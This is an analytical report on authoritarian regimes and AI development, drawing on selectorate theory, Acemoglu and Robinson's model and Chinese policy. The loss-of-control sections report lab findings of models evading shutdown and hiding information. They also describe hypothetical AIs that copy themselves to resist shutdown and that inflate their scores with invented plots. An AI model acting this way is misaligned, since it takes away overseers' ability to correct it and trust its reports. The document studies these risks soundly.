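# Whether authoritarian states can be trusted to pursue aligned AI: how the need to stay in power affects AI development

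## What it means to trust an authoritarian state with AI

An authoritarian state is one whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and competitive elections. China, Russia and the Gulf monarchies are all authoritarian, and all are putting money and political attention into artificial intelligence (AI). China is considerably closer than the others to the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable AI models at a given time.

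Leaders everywhere want to stay in office, but authoritarian leaders usually have more to lose, because they may face prison or exile if they fall from power. Political scientists therefore often assume that an authoritarian government's first priority is regime survival, which means keeping the ruler or the ruling party in power. If they are right, that priority should affect the AI the state builds.

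Whether to trust an authoritarian state with AI depends on three separate questions: whether the regime would try to build AI that obeys its controllers, whether it could succeed, and whose interests that AI would serve. A ruler who fears rivals has an obvious reason to want obedient AI, and Chinese officials have publicly warned about AI escaping human control. But the regime might still fail, since no developer in any country has a fully dependable way to make advanced AI do what it is meant to do. If it succeeded, it could still use the AI against its own citizens.

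### Aligned with whom

Researchers call an AI system aligned when it does what it is meant to do. This definition doesn't specify whose intentions count, so two narrower terms are useful. Controller-aligned AI does whatever its controllers intend. Publicly aligned AI does what it is meant to do and also serves the interests of the general population. If a face-recognition system reliably finds the people an interior ministry is looking for, it is controller-aligned, whether those people are kidnappers or trade unionists. It is arguably publicly aligned only if the ministry is looking for kidnappers.

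People disagree about what "the interests of the population" means, and authoritarian rule makes those interests harder to identify. Where citizens cannot vote freely or publish complaints, outsiders have little evidence of what they want, and the rulers may have little more. A rough test of an AI system is whether the people it affects would keep it if they knew how it worked and could dismiss those who run it.

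The term "controllers" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the engineers who train a model, the company that owns it, the ministry that commissions it or the country's leader. They may want different things, so a model that obeys one of them can fail another.

### Loss of control

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing it rule by rule. The model produces answers or actions, software scores them, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody can read the finished parameters as a set of rules, so developers find out what a model does mostly by testing it. The model may turn out to pursue something that earned high scores in training but differs from what they wanted.

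In a chatbot this is often just a nuisance. It matters more in an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself with access to computers, money or machinery. An agent gets further with almost any goal if it keeps running, so training can produce a tendency to avoid being switched off that nobody asked for and that requires no malice or fear. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals that no person or government can correct or stop.

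Some of the behaviours that could lead to loss of control over AI have already appeared in laboratories. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese essay on AI and world order, describes controlled experiments in which frontier models drifted from their goals, tried to exploit system flaws, deliberately hid information and in some scenarios tended to evade shutdown instructions. Such behaviour becomes loss of control only when the people in charge can no longer intervene.

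Somebody still controls an AI that malfunctions or disobeys, as long as engineers can retrain it or turn it off. When an autopilot has a dangerous fault, regulators ground the aircraft and engineers fix the software. If an AI refused an order to fire on a crowd, the ruler would call that a failure, though the crowd would not. An AI that no ruler could ever retrain to fire would protect the crowd more securely, but nobody could correct it if its other goals proved bad.

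### Four outcomes

Control and purpose vary separately, which gives four possible results.

- Controlled AI that serves the public. A hospital system reads chest images for signs of tuberculosis. It finds what a specialist would find, and the staff can overrule it or switch it off.
- Controlled AI that serves the rulers. In June 2022 people who had lost access to their savings in rural Chinese banks set out for the city of Zhengzhou to protest. Officials there turned the codes on their Covid health apps red, which barred them from travelling. The software was simple by today's standards, and it did exactly what its operators told it to do.
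- Uncontrolled AI built for the public. An energy ministry puts an AI in charge of the national grid and trains it to prevent blackouts. When engineers try to take it offline for repairs, the system treats the shutdown as a cause of blackouts, copies itself to other machines and locks them out.
- Uncontrolled AI built for a ruler. A security service trains an AI to uncover plots and scores it by the number it finds. Invented plots score as well as real ones. The officials who notice the problem become the next suspects, and the system already runs the records and communications they would need to stop it.

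Unlike the grid and the plot-hunter, the health codes are real. Local governments had introduced them to contain an epidemic, so the Zhengzhou officials could use them against protesters just by giving an instruction, without any new engineering. The city later disciplined several of those officials, which also shows that it can be unclear who the "ruler" is when local officials control the system.

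Hypothetical numbers show how the three questions combine. Suppose a regime has a 90% chance of seriously trying to build obedient AI, a 50% chance of succeeding if it tries, and a 30% chance of using obedient AI for the public's benefit. The chance of publicly aligned AI is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 14%, and the chance of obedient AI that serves the ruler is about 32%. The remaining 55% is the chance of uncontrolled AI, counting a regime that never tries as one that fails. If technical progress raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%, the chance of uncontrolled AI falls to 19% and the chance of publicly aligned AI rises to 24%, but the chance of AI that serves the ruler rises to 57%, making it the most likely result. Better alignment techniques help everyone avoid losing control of AI, but they don't change whom a regime uses it to serve.

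People who accept this still disagree about how much to welcome it. Optimists point out that even a selfish ruler prefers prosperous subjects to poor ones, other things being equal, and that harsh regimes have sometimes softened over decades, which can only happen if humans still make the decisions. Pessimists answer that this preference seldom prevails when a reform would weaken the ruler, and that obedient AI could remove the pressures that made earlier regimes soften. The disagreement depends on whether a ruler with such AI would still need anything from the population.

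### Trust as prediction and trust as reliance

Trust can mean predicting, from someone's interests, abilities and record, that they will behave in a certain way. It can also mean relying on them without checking. A bank that is confident its cashiers are honest but still counts the tills every evening trusts them only in the first sense.

A favourable prediction is therefore not enough to justify dropping the checks. A check is worth making if it costs less than the damage from a broken promise, multiplied by the probability that the state breaks its word and the probability that the check catches the breach in time to prevent the damage. With a 2% chance of a breach, a check that works half the time and damage of $10 billion, a check is worth up to $100 million. The damage from losing control of advanced AI could be far larger, so even a government that outsiders judged 99% reliable would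 be worth inspecting, if inspection were possible. Where it is impossible, other states have to decide whether to rely on the regime without any checks.

A regime can also be predictable without having good intentions. An observer might be equally confident that it will guard its AI against sabotage and that it will use that AI to find dissidents, since both would help it stay in power. Secrecy makes such predictions less reliable, because outsiders have fewer ways to discover their mistakes when a state has no free press or independent courts. Some people conclude that democracies should lead in AI, but that claim needs separate evidence.

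### Kinds of authoritarian regime

Political scientists, many of them building on Barbara Geddes's work, commonly sort authoritarian regimes by who holds power and who could take it away.

In a single-party regime, such as China, Vietnam or the former Soviet Union, one party controls appointments and policy and expects to outlive any one leader. The Chinese Communist Party has around 100 million members, whose careers depend on its future. That gives its leaders a reason to care about dangers decades away, and a large organisation through which to act on them. The party also has a strong interest in AI that keeps it in charge.

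In a personal regime, one leader dominates the army, the security services and any ruling party. Russia under Vladimir Putin is the usual example. Such a leader may discount what happens after he is gone, and few people around him can safely tell him that a favourite project is dangerous. His interests can diverge most from the public's because he answers to so few people.

Military regimes are run by a group of officers, as in Argentina from 1976 to 1983. Geddes found that these regimes tend to be the shortest-lived, partly because officers care about the unity of the army and can return to the barracks. A junta would probably value AI for weapons and internal order, and may not stay in power long enough to finish a slow research programme. No military regime is near the AI frontier today.

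In the Gulf monarchies, a family holds the top offices and expects to pass them on to its heirs, which gives it reason to plan for the long term. Oil and gas revenue lets the family buy technology without first persuading taxpayers, and also buy public support.

Real governments mix these types. Xi Jinping's removal of presidential term limits in 2018 moved China some way towards personal rule, and Iran's clerical system fits none of the four neatly. The mix changes the predictions, because the more a party regime depends on one man, the weaker its long institutional horizon becomes as a reason to trust it.

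### How near the frontier authoritarian states are

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many tests into a single score. According to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, held all of the top ten places on 8 December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47.

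Earlier reports gave a very different impression. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described the gap between the top US and Chinese models as almost completely closed. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) noted that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July, shortly after its release. In October, the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

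Part of the change comes from Artificial Analysis revising its index on 27 October. The new index gives more weight to questions or answers that developers cannot see in advance, and 55% of the total to complex tasks for agents. Chinese models do worse on those. Huxiu reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in a test of autonomous research, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%. The 4-point gap in January therefore cannot be compared directly with the 18-point gap in December. But part of the change is real, because the gap on the new index alone grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best US score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

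The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, looked only at hacking skills and put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. By late November, Ahmed (2026) described a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Most of this evidence fits a lag of four to nine months, with the larger figures more plausible at the end of the year.

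*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the two institutes ran together in July. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best US models completed 28.5. On 41 tasks that asked for a working attack on a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, full control over what the target runs. The best US models did so on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot has since published the parameters, making Kimi K3 an open-weight model that others can run and alter and that Moonshot cannot withdraw.

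Differences in computing power may widen the gap further. Huxiu cites an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek by the end of 2026. China is still close enough that its developers may build a model with a dangerous ability within a year of that ability appearing in the United States.

### Who directs, funds and owns the developers

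China's best-known AI companies did not begin as state laboratories. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). When the company first took outside money in June 2026, Liang contributed 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan himself and stayed in charge (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions have since invested in DeepSeek, in a round of nearly $16 billion (The Information, *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*).

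The Chinese government influences AI developers, including DeepSeek, that private founders may still control. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that the state has become the country's largest technology venture investor. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the directions in which Chinese companies compete to both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. A report from the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) goes further and calls the release of open-weight models a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent on China. However, the committee is an open critic of Beijing, and commercial motives would also explain why a company with less computing power gives its models away. The evidence for state funding is stronger than the evidence for a single plan. A prediction about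 Chinese AI therefore has to account for both the government's influence and the founders' control.

Russia and the Gulf monarchies have no model in the Artificial Analysis top ten, and their governments have closer ties to the companies that develop AI. The Russian state owns a majority of Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat models. Abu Dhabi's government funds the institute that develops the Falcon models. The national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, a brother of its president, chairs the AI company G42. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched its own AI company, Humain, in 2025 with the crown prince as chairman.

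Gulf rulers also buy AI technology that they cannot yet build. In 2025 G42 and OpenAI announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, with US chips. A ruler who uses a US model leaves much of the alignment work to a foreign company, while his state keeps the site, the electricity and a say in who may use the machines.

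## How the need to stay in power affects what rulers fund and what they block

A government decides how much of its budget to spend on AI and which AI to forbid. A ruler who puts staying in power first will base both decisions partly on how they affect his own position. Selectorate theory, which a group of US political scientists developed around 2000, relates what a government buys to the number of people whose support its leader needs. A model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describes when a ruler will block a technology that would make his country richer. Neither theory was about AI, so both need some adapting.

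### Whose support the ruler needs

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone with some formal or practical say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest number of those people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules fix the size of the coalition. In a single-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members, and the coalition a few hundred officials, generals and heads of state companies.

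The leader collects revenue and can spend it on public goods or private goods. A public good, such as clean air or the rule of law, reaches everyone. A private good, such as a bribe, a monopoly or a well-paid post, goes only to the people the leader picks. He keeps the rest of the revenue for his own purposes.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of a leader with $1,000, which would pay for a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If he needs ten supporters, he can give them $100 each instead, and they will prefer the cash. If he needs 100 supporters, he can give them only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to supporters when he needs 50 of them. The leader is equally selfish in each case, but his choice depends on how many people he must satisfy.

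Most real policies mix the two kinds of good. Robert Bates studied African governments that bought all their farmers' crops at below the world market price, then gave selected farmers cheap loans, seed and fertiliser. A higher price would have helped every farmer, but the government could not have withheld it from opponents. In AI policy, a government can likewise make computing power cheaper for every company, or keep it scarce and allocate it to companies it trusts.

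### Why supporters stay loyal

In the theory, a ruler with few supporters doesn't have to spend everything he has to keep them, even though a challenger can offer more, because they can't rely on a challenger's promises. The ruler has already chosen the people he likes best, and they expect their payments to continue. A challenger may need their help to take office, but once there he will choose his own favourites. If he needs W supporters and can choose them from S people, each defector has only a W/S chance of keeping a place, which is 0.5% when W is 100 and S is 20,000.

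The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that a supporter's satisfaction is √x + √g, where x is the amount of the public good and g is the private payment to each supporter. The square roots mean that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. One unit of the public good costs p, and one more unit of private payment for every supporter costs W. At the best split, an extra dollar does as much for supporters whichever way the ruler spends it:

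1/(2p√x) = 1/(2W√g), so W√g = p√x.

The public good (px) therefore makes up W/(W + p) of the ruler's spending, and private payments (Wg) make up the rest. With p = 1,000, the public good's share is 9% when he needs 100 supporters and 91% when he needs 10,000.

We can now work out how much the ruler has to spend in total. A challenger can offer to spend all of this year's revenue. After that, a supporter who defects has a W/S chance of getting the full package, and otherwise gets only the public good. The ruler survives if his steady offer is worth at least as much to supporters as defecting. Suppose also that they value a payment next year half as much as the same payment today.

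| Supporters needed (W) | Selectorate (S) | Public good's share of spending | Share of revenue the ruler keeps | Public good as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 9% | 72% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 200 | 9% | 53% | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 91% | 9% | 83% |

A ruler can pay supporters less when the selectorate is large, because many other people could take their places. The ruler in the top row keeps 72% of the revenue, but he would keep 53% if only 200 people were eligible. The public gets very little in either case and does well only in the bottom row, where the coalition itself is large.

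When supporters are more patient, everyone except the ruler is worse off. If supporters valued next year's payment at 90% of today's, the ruler in the top row could keep their support by spending about 1% of the revenue, because they would have more to lose by defecting. A party with a long horizon may therefore not govern more carefully, since officials who expect decades of privileges are less likely to turn against a leader who handles distant dangers badly.

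### When outsiders can revolt

In this basic version, people outside the coalition have no influence. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, add the possibility of a revolution. Public goods now help the ruler by making people more productive, which raises tax revenue, and more content. But some of them, which the paper calls core public goods, also help people organise against him. Examples are a free press and freedom of assembly.

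A ruler who faces a credible threat of revolt can provide more public goods so that fewer people want to revolt, or cut them so that fewer people are able to. In one numerical example, a ruler who needs fewer than 39 supporters is safe because his subjects cannot organise, and one who needs more than 662 is safe because his subjects are fairly satisfied. Between those numbers he must respond, and he does better by cutting public goods if he needs up to 494 supporters and by providing more if he needs a larger number. Cutting also helps him because supporters who live mainly on private payments are more afraid of losing their places.

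Rulers can cut public goods more easily when their income does not depend on the population's work. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994, using oil exports and foreign aid to measure such income. They measured core public goods by civil liberties, the number of radios, the number of general strikes and whether the government reported its tax revenue. Where unrest was rising and the coalition was very small, oil or aid worth an extra 10% of national income was associated with a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation in these goods five years later. In countries with large coalitions, it made no difference.

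The measures are rough. General strikes count as a sign of freedom in one index and of revolutionary threat in another, so the two indexes partly overlap. Using only a standard civil liberties score gave similar results, which makes the finding more believable.

For AI, the distinction between core and other public goods is probably more useful than the distinction between public and private goods. A model that reads X-rays raises output without helping a protest movement, while a model that answers political questions freely, translates foreign news and helps strangers plan a meeting might help protesters a great deal. A threatened ruler with a small coalition therefore has reason to fund the X-ray model and restrict the other. He also has reason to pay for AI that watches crowds, and economists have found that unrest increases Chinese police purchases of face recognition.

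### How well the evidence supports the theory

The main statistical tests of selectorate theory appeared in a 2003 book by the same group, *The Logic of Political Survival*. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) found a serious mistake in them. Countries with large winning coalitions are usually democracies, and the two measures have a correlation of about 0.8. To show that coalition size matters in its own right, the tests needed to hold democracy constant, but they held constant only the part of each country's democracy score that coalition size could not predict. The estimated effect of coalition size therefore included the effect of everything the two measures had in common, just as if the tests had left democracy out.

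Clarke and Stone reran 70 of the estimates with democracy properly included. In 33 of them, the effect of coalition size either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction, and in 64 the original method had exaggerated it. The book had linked the largest coalitions with 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, more than four times the corrected estimate. The estimated effect on government spending changed from an increase of about 2 percentage points of national income to a decrease of more than 4. A few results, including those for trade and the number of doctors, held up or grew stronger.

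In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests without it, this time controlling for the elements of democracy other than coalition size. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and it explained more of the variation than the rest of democracy did for 25 of them. How much this shows depends heavily on whether coalition size can sensibly be separated from the rest of democracy, since fair elections are a large part of what makes a coalition large. Both sides' results fit the broad claim that governments answerable to many people provide more public goods, but the two sides disagree about which feature of democracy is responsible.

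That disagreement matters a lot for comparisons between authoritarian states, though little for a comparison of China with Denmark. The coalition measure has only five possible values, so it can't distinguish a leader who depends on several hundred officials from one who depends on a dozen.

Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, doubt that the concepts of selectorate and winning coalition fit authoritarian states, where formal rules for replacing a leader may not exist or may not matter. They also object to how the two groups are measured and to the theory's restrictive assumptions, and they call it a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule. In China, for example, the selectorate could be the party's whole membership, the 200-odd full members of the Central Committee who formally elect the top leadership, or the few people who agree on the names beforehand.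 Depending on the choice, the ratio of winning coalition to selectorate (W/S) could be close to zero or above a half. The theory is a reasonable guide to why authoritarian rulers tend to favour insiders, but nobody can use it to calculate how much Xi Jinping will spend on safe AI.

### When a ruler blocks a useful technology

Selectorate theory treats revenue as something the ruler divides up, so it doesn't explain why he would reject a technology that raises revenue. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that such a technology may also make his removal more likely, which they call the political replacement effect. New industries can enrich people outside the ruling group, bring workers together in cities, or upset arrangements the ruler has learned to manage.

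In their view, losing money is not enough to make a ruling group block progress, because a group that keeps its power can tax the winners to recover its losses. If it loses power, nobody can credibly promise to compensate it, because the new rulers would have no reason to pay.

In the model, a new technology costs nothing and multiplies the country's output by α, which is greater than 1. The ruler lives on taxes and gets nothing once he loses office. Citizens bear an unpredictable cost if they remove him, which averages μ if he has allowed the technology and γμ if he has blocked it, where γ is at least 1. A higher μ means he is more secure, and a higher γ means the technology would reduce his security more.

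Citizens keep a ruler who allows the technology unless removing him would actually be a gain. They are harder on a ruler who blocks it, since a successor would bring in the technology and raise output by α − 1. With the cost spread evenly over a range of one unit, Acemoglu and Robinson get these chances of survival, which cannot go below 0 or above 1:

- ½ + μ if the ruler allows the technology;
- ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks it.

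If he survives after allowing it, he also has α times as much to tax. He therefore blocks the technology when ½ + γμ − (α − 1) is greater than α(½ + μ), which simplifies to

γ > α + 1.5(α − 1)/μ.

A large gain in output makes blocking less attractive, and a large loss of security makes it more attractive. The effect of μ is less obvious. The table below uses the example of a technology that raises output by 10% (α = 1.1) and would halve the ruler's advantage (γ = 2). Each payoff is the chance of survival multiplied by output.

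| Ruler's security (μ) | Survival if he allows it | Survival if he blocks it | Payoffs: allow, block | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, strong rivals | 52% | 44% | 0.57, 0.44 | Allow |
| 0.2, partly secure | 70% | 80% | 0.77, 0.80 | Block |
| 0.5, entrenched | 100% | 100% | 1.10, 1.00 | Allow |

A ruler with strong rivals has almost no advantage to protect, and he will fall if he doesn't deliver growth. An entrenched ruler will survive either way, so he may as well take the extra revenue. Only the partly secure ruler gives up 10% of output to improve his chances of staying in power. As a ruler's security rises, blocking therefore becomes more likely at first and then less likely. Weakening an entrenched dictatorship a little could make it more hostile to new technology.

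Acemoglu and Robinson extend the model in two ways that matter for AI. Income that depends on holding office but not on the new technology, such as land rents, makes rulers more likely to block the technology. An educated workforce makes them less likely to, because it increases the gain from new industries. A foreign threat also discourages blocking, since a backward country is easier to invade. Suppose the partly secure ruler in the table faces an enemy, and has a 50% chance of escaping invasion if he blocks the technology and a 55% chance if he allows it. His payoff from blocking falls to 0.40 and his payoff from allowing it falls to 0.42, so he now allows it.

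### Railways and revolutions

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why some countries industrialised quickly in the nineteenth century and others did not. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway because he feared it would bring revolution, and Austria got its first steam line only after his death in 1835. In Russia, Nicholas I's finance minister rejected railway proposals because trains encouraged "frequent and useless travel". According to Acemoglu and Robinson, Russia built only one line during Nicholas's reign, from 1825 to 1855.

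Defeat in the Crimean War changed Russian policy. Alexander II built railways, freed the serfs and reformed the courts because he saw that a backward Russia was vulnerable. The earlier fears proved well founded, as industry created a new class of urban workers who took part in the strikes of 1902 and 1903 and the 1905 revolution.

British landowners did not resist industrialisation, although it eventually reduced the value of their land. The House of Lords protected them, and many had money in trade. Prussian landowners were hostile to industrialisation at first but accepted it after the 1848 revolutions, when they formed an alliance with industrialists that kept them in power. In the United States, politicians faced too much competition to block it.

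Japan is the most instructive case for modern China. The arrival of an American fleet in 1853 convinced its ruling class that it had to industrialise or submit. The new government adopted foreign technology and removed the regional lords who might have used that technology to challenge it. It left much of industry to a small group of wealthy families in close contact with officials, and it copied a Prussian constitution that kept an oligarchy in charge. In the model's terms, the Japanese leaders accepted the gain in output and worked to lower γ, the damage to their security.

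The Ottoman sultan Selim III also began reforming his army and finances because of foreign enemies, in the 1790s, but in 1807 the groups that stood to lose from the reforms deposed him. A ruler may therefore have more to fear from the people around him than from those his technology would enrich.

These cases fit the model, but Acemoglu and Robinson chose the values of μ and γ after the fact. The rulers of China and the Ottoman Empire look deeply entrenched, which in the model should have made them welcome industry. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that these rulers were less secure than they seemed, or that industry would have damaged their position unusually badly. Both explanations are plausible, but when the values can be chosen this freely, the model can fit almost any outcome. Acemoglu and Robinson call for independent measures of political competition and of rulers' attitudes to technology.

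### China's technology companies, 2020 to 2022

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, two days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have raised at least $34 billion, a world record at the time.

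Regulators soon acted against other companies too. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for forcing merchants to sell only on its site. In July the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company listed in New York, and a year later it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan. The government also barred companies that tutored children in school subjects from making a profit, and limited online gaming for under-18s to about three hours a week. Chinese technology shares lost more than a trillion dollars in value, though lockdowns and rising interest rates caused some of that loss.

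The political replacement effect offers one explanation. A party that is secure but not certain of its future might well give up some growth to prevent a rival centre of power from forming. Ant's payment app had about a billion users, and its owner was rich, famous and willing to contradict officials in public. The Ant decision came so soon after the speech that the timing supports this reading.

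Ordinary regulatory concerns also explain much of the crackdown. Ant arranged huge volumes of consumer loans while banks carried nearly all the risk, which would worry any financial regulator. European and US authorities were pursuing large technology companies over similar conduct. The limits on tutoring and gaming responded to complaints from parents, and they hit companies with no obvious political ambitions. The motives were probably mixed, and outsiders cannot establish how much each one mattered.

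But the government did not block the technology. Alibaba, Ant and Didi stayed in business, and mobile payments remained part of daily life. State bodies took small stakes with special rights in units of some internet companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Officials let the companies keep producing but reduced their owners' independence, which looks more like Japan after 1868 than Russia under Nicholas I.

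In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, political scientist Kaire (2026) sees a similar policy in AI. Kaire notes that one of Xi's closest allies leads the new Central Science and Technology Commission, which oversees the sector. The state promotes AI companies that fit Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. New business leaders who owe their success to Xi could become an alternative base of support and make him less dependent on the party's established elite. Kaire adds that nobody yet knows how far this has gone.

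Rulers and their supporters can have different interests in new technology. Kaire's research on autocracies that opened up their economies found that about half of them then became more repressive. He argues that insiders feared competition from new business owners and political opponents, and that leaders cracked down on outsiders to reassure the insiders. An AI boom could have the same effect wherever the old elite is strong enough to make demands. A leader facing a weak elite can instead replace it with people from the AI industry.

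### "AI Plus"

By 2025 the Chinese government was promoting AI in almost every part of the economy. In February Xi held a televised meeting with private business leaders, including Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. In August China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), released its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, which encourage open-source AI. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) lists six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's well-being, governance and global cooperation. The government wants AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% penetration in these areas by 2027.

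The outline of the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 has since called for the programme's full implementation, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) describes more than 30 national bases where companies can test applications, and a planning official named mining, work at height and disaster response as priorities.

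How far AI has spread is less clear. Xinhua reports that the planning agency puts AI's penetration in key industries above 80%. An industry ministry official quoted in Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) said that adoption among larger manufacturing companies had passed 30%. The two figures cover different groups, and the higher one may count industries where AI use has only begun. Even 30% would be high if the government were trying to hold the technology back.

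Acemoglu and Robinson's model allows at least three explanations for this enthusiasm. The party may feel so secure that it has little to fear from AI. It may feel threatened from abroad, since the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and Chinese leaders regard AI as central to the rivalry. Or the party's own earlier restrictions may have worked, so that an AI boom no longer creates independent magnates. The third explanation best fits the order of events, but the foreign threat grew over the same years, and one country's history is not enough to separate the two. A better test would be how the party treats a Chinese AI founder who becomes as rich and outspoken as Ma once was.

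The programme's controls also fit the third explanation. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy*, a summary and translation of the document, mentions an emphasis on the role of state capital, along with better systems for assessing security and registering AI services with the authorities. The programme also encourages open-source AI, which fits less well because officials cannot recall a model once its parameters are public. They appear to accept this loss of control in exchange for faster adoption and influence abroad.

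Selectorate theory explains "AI Plus" less well. It predicts that a leader with a small coalition will neglect things that benefit everyone, yet safer mines and better hospitals benefit people with no say in choosing China's leaders. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's version explains the policy better. Medical and industrial AI raises output and reduces discontent without helping anyone to organise, so even a ruler who fears revolt has reason to provide it.

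### What this implies for AI safety

Many of the harms AI can do fall on people outside the winning coalition. Suppose a system for deciding welfare claims wrongly cuts off payments, costing claimants $1 billion a year, and fixing it would cost $100 million. If the ruler feels only 2% of the harm, through lost taxes and a little more unrest, his loss is $20 million, and he will leave the system as it is. He can also protect his supporters separately, by giving them a human official to call or exempting them from surveillance. Leniency towards a favoured company that sells unsafe AI is itself a private good.

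A loss of control over AI would be different, because the ruler could not exempt anyone from it. If an AI system seized the state's communications or weapons, he would lose his office and everything he uses to reward his supporters. His supporters also have strong reasons to want protection, since their privileges would disappear with the regime. Preventing a loss of control is therefore a public good that even a ruler with a very small coalition wants.

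An authoritarian ruler may still spend too little on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. If staying in office is worth $200 billion to him, he will pay up to $2 billion to reduce the risk by one percentage point. If the population would lose $50 trillion, the same reduction is worth $500 billion to them. Democratic leaders would not suffer all the losses from a catastrophe either, but they need the support of a larger share of the people who would be harmed.

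Safety research on making models obey instructions helps a ruler control both the AI and the people who use it. Public accident reports, independent tests and protection for engineers who speak out also make AI safer, but they resemble the free press and open government that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith count as core public goods. A ruler who fears revolt could sincerely fund the research and suppress the reporting. His engineers would then learn less from other people's failures, and outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the research was working.

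Acemoglu and Robinson's model needs a larger change before it fits dangerous AI. They assume that a new technology always benefits society, so blocking it always harms the public. If the technology carries a risk of catastrophe, a ruler who blocks it for selfish reasons may be protecting the public. Foreign threats pushed Russia into building railways, and they could also push a government into deploying AI that it does not know how to control.

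More worryingly, the model's assumption that a ruler gets nothing after losing office makes being overthrown and losing control of AI equally bad for him. Suppose that with cautious development he has a 10% chance of falling to rivals, at home or abroad, and no risk of losing control. Fast development cuts the first risk to 4% but adds a 5% chance of losing control. His chance of survival rises from 90% to about 91%, so he chooses fast development. Most of his subjects would survive a change of ruler, and some would welcome it, but they now face a 5% risk of disaster. A ruler who expected a comfortable exile, or who cared about what happened to his children or his party after his fall, would consider losing control worse than being overthrown and would be more cautious.

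## How demand for surveillance steers AI research

The political replacement effect gives rulers a reason to block technologies that weaken them. They have a reason to support surveillance AI, however, because it can help them find and deter opponents. Companies that sell it to governments gain money and data, which may affect what they develop for other customers.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy more face recognition technology, whether these purchases reduce later unrest, and whether the contracts lead companies to develop more software.

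### Protests and police purchases

Beraja and colleagues drew 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats, from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. They also matched nearly 3 million government contracts published by China's finance ministry against a list of 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies. They found 28,023 contracts between these companies and police or other public security bodies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

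Beraja and colleagues compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), its police signed 0.2 standard deviations more face-recognition contracts in the next quarter. The police seem to have been reacting to the unrest, since contracts were only slightly more common just before it and the increase faded later.

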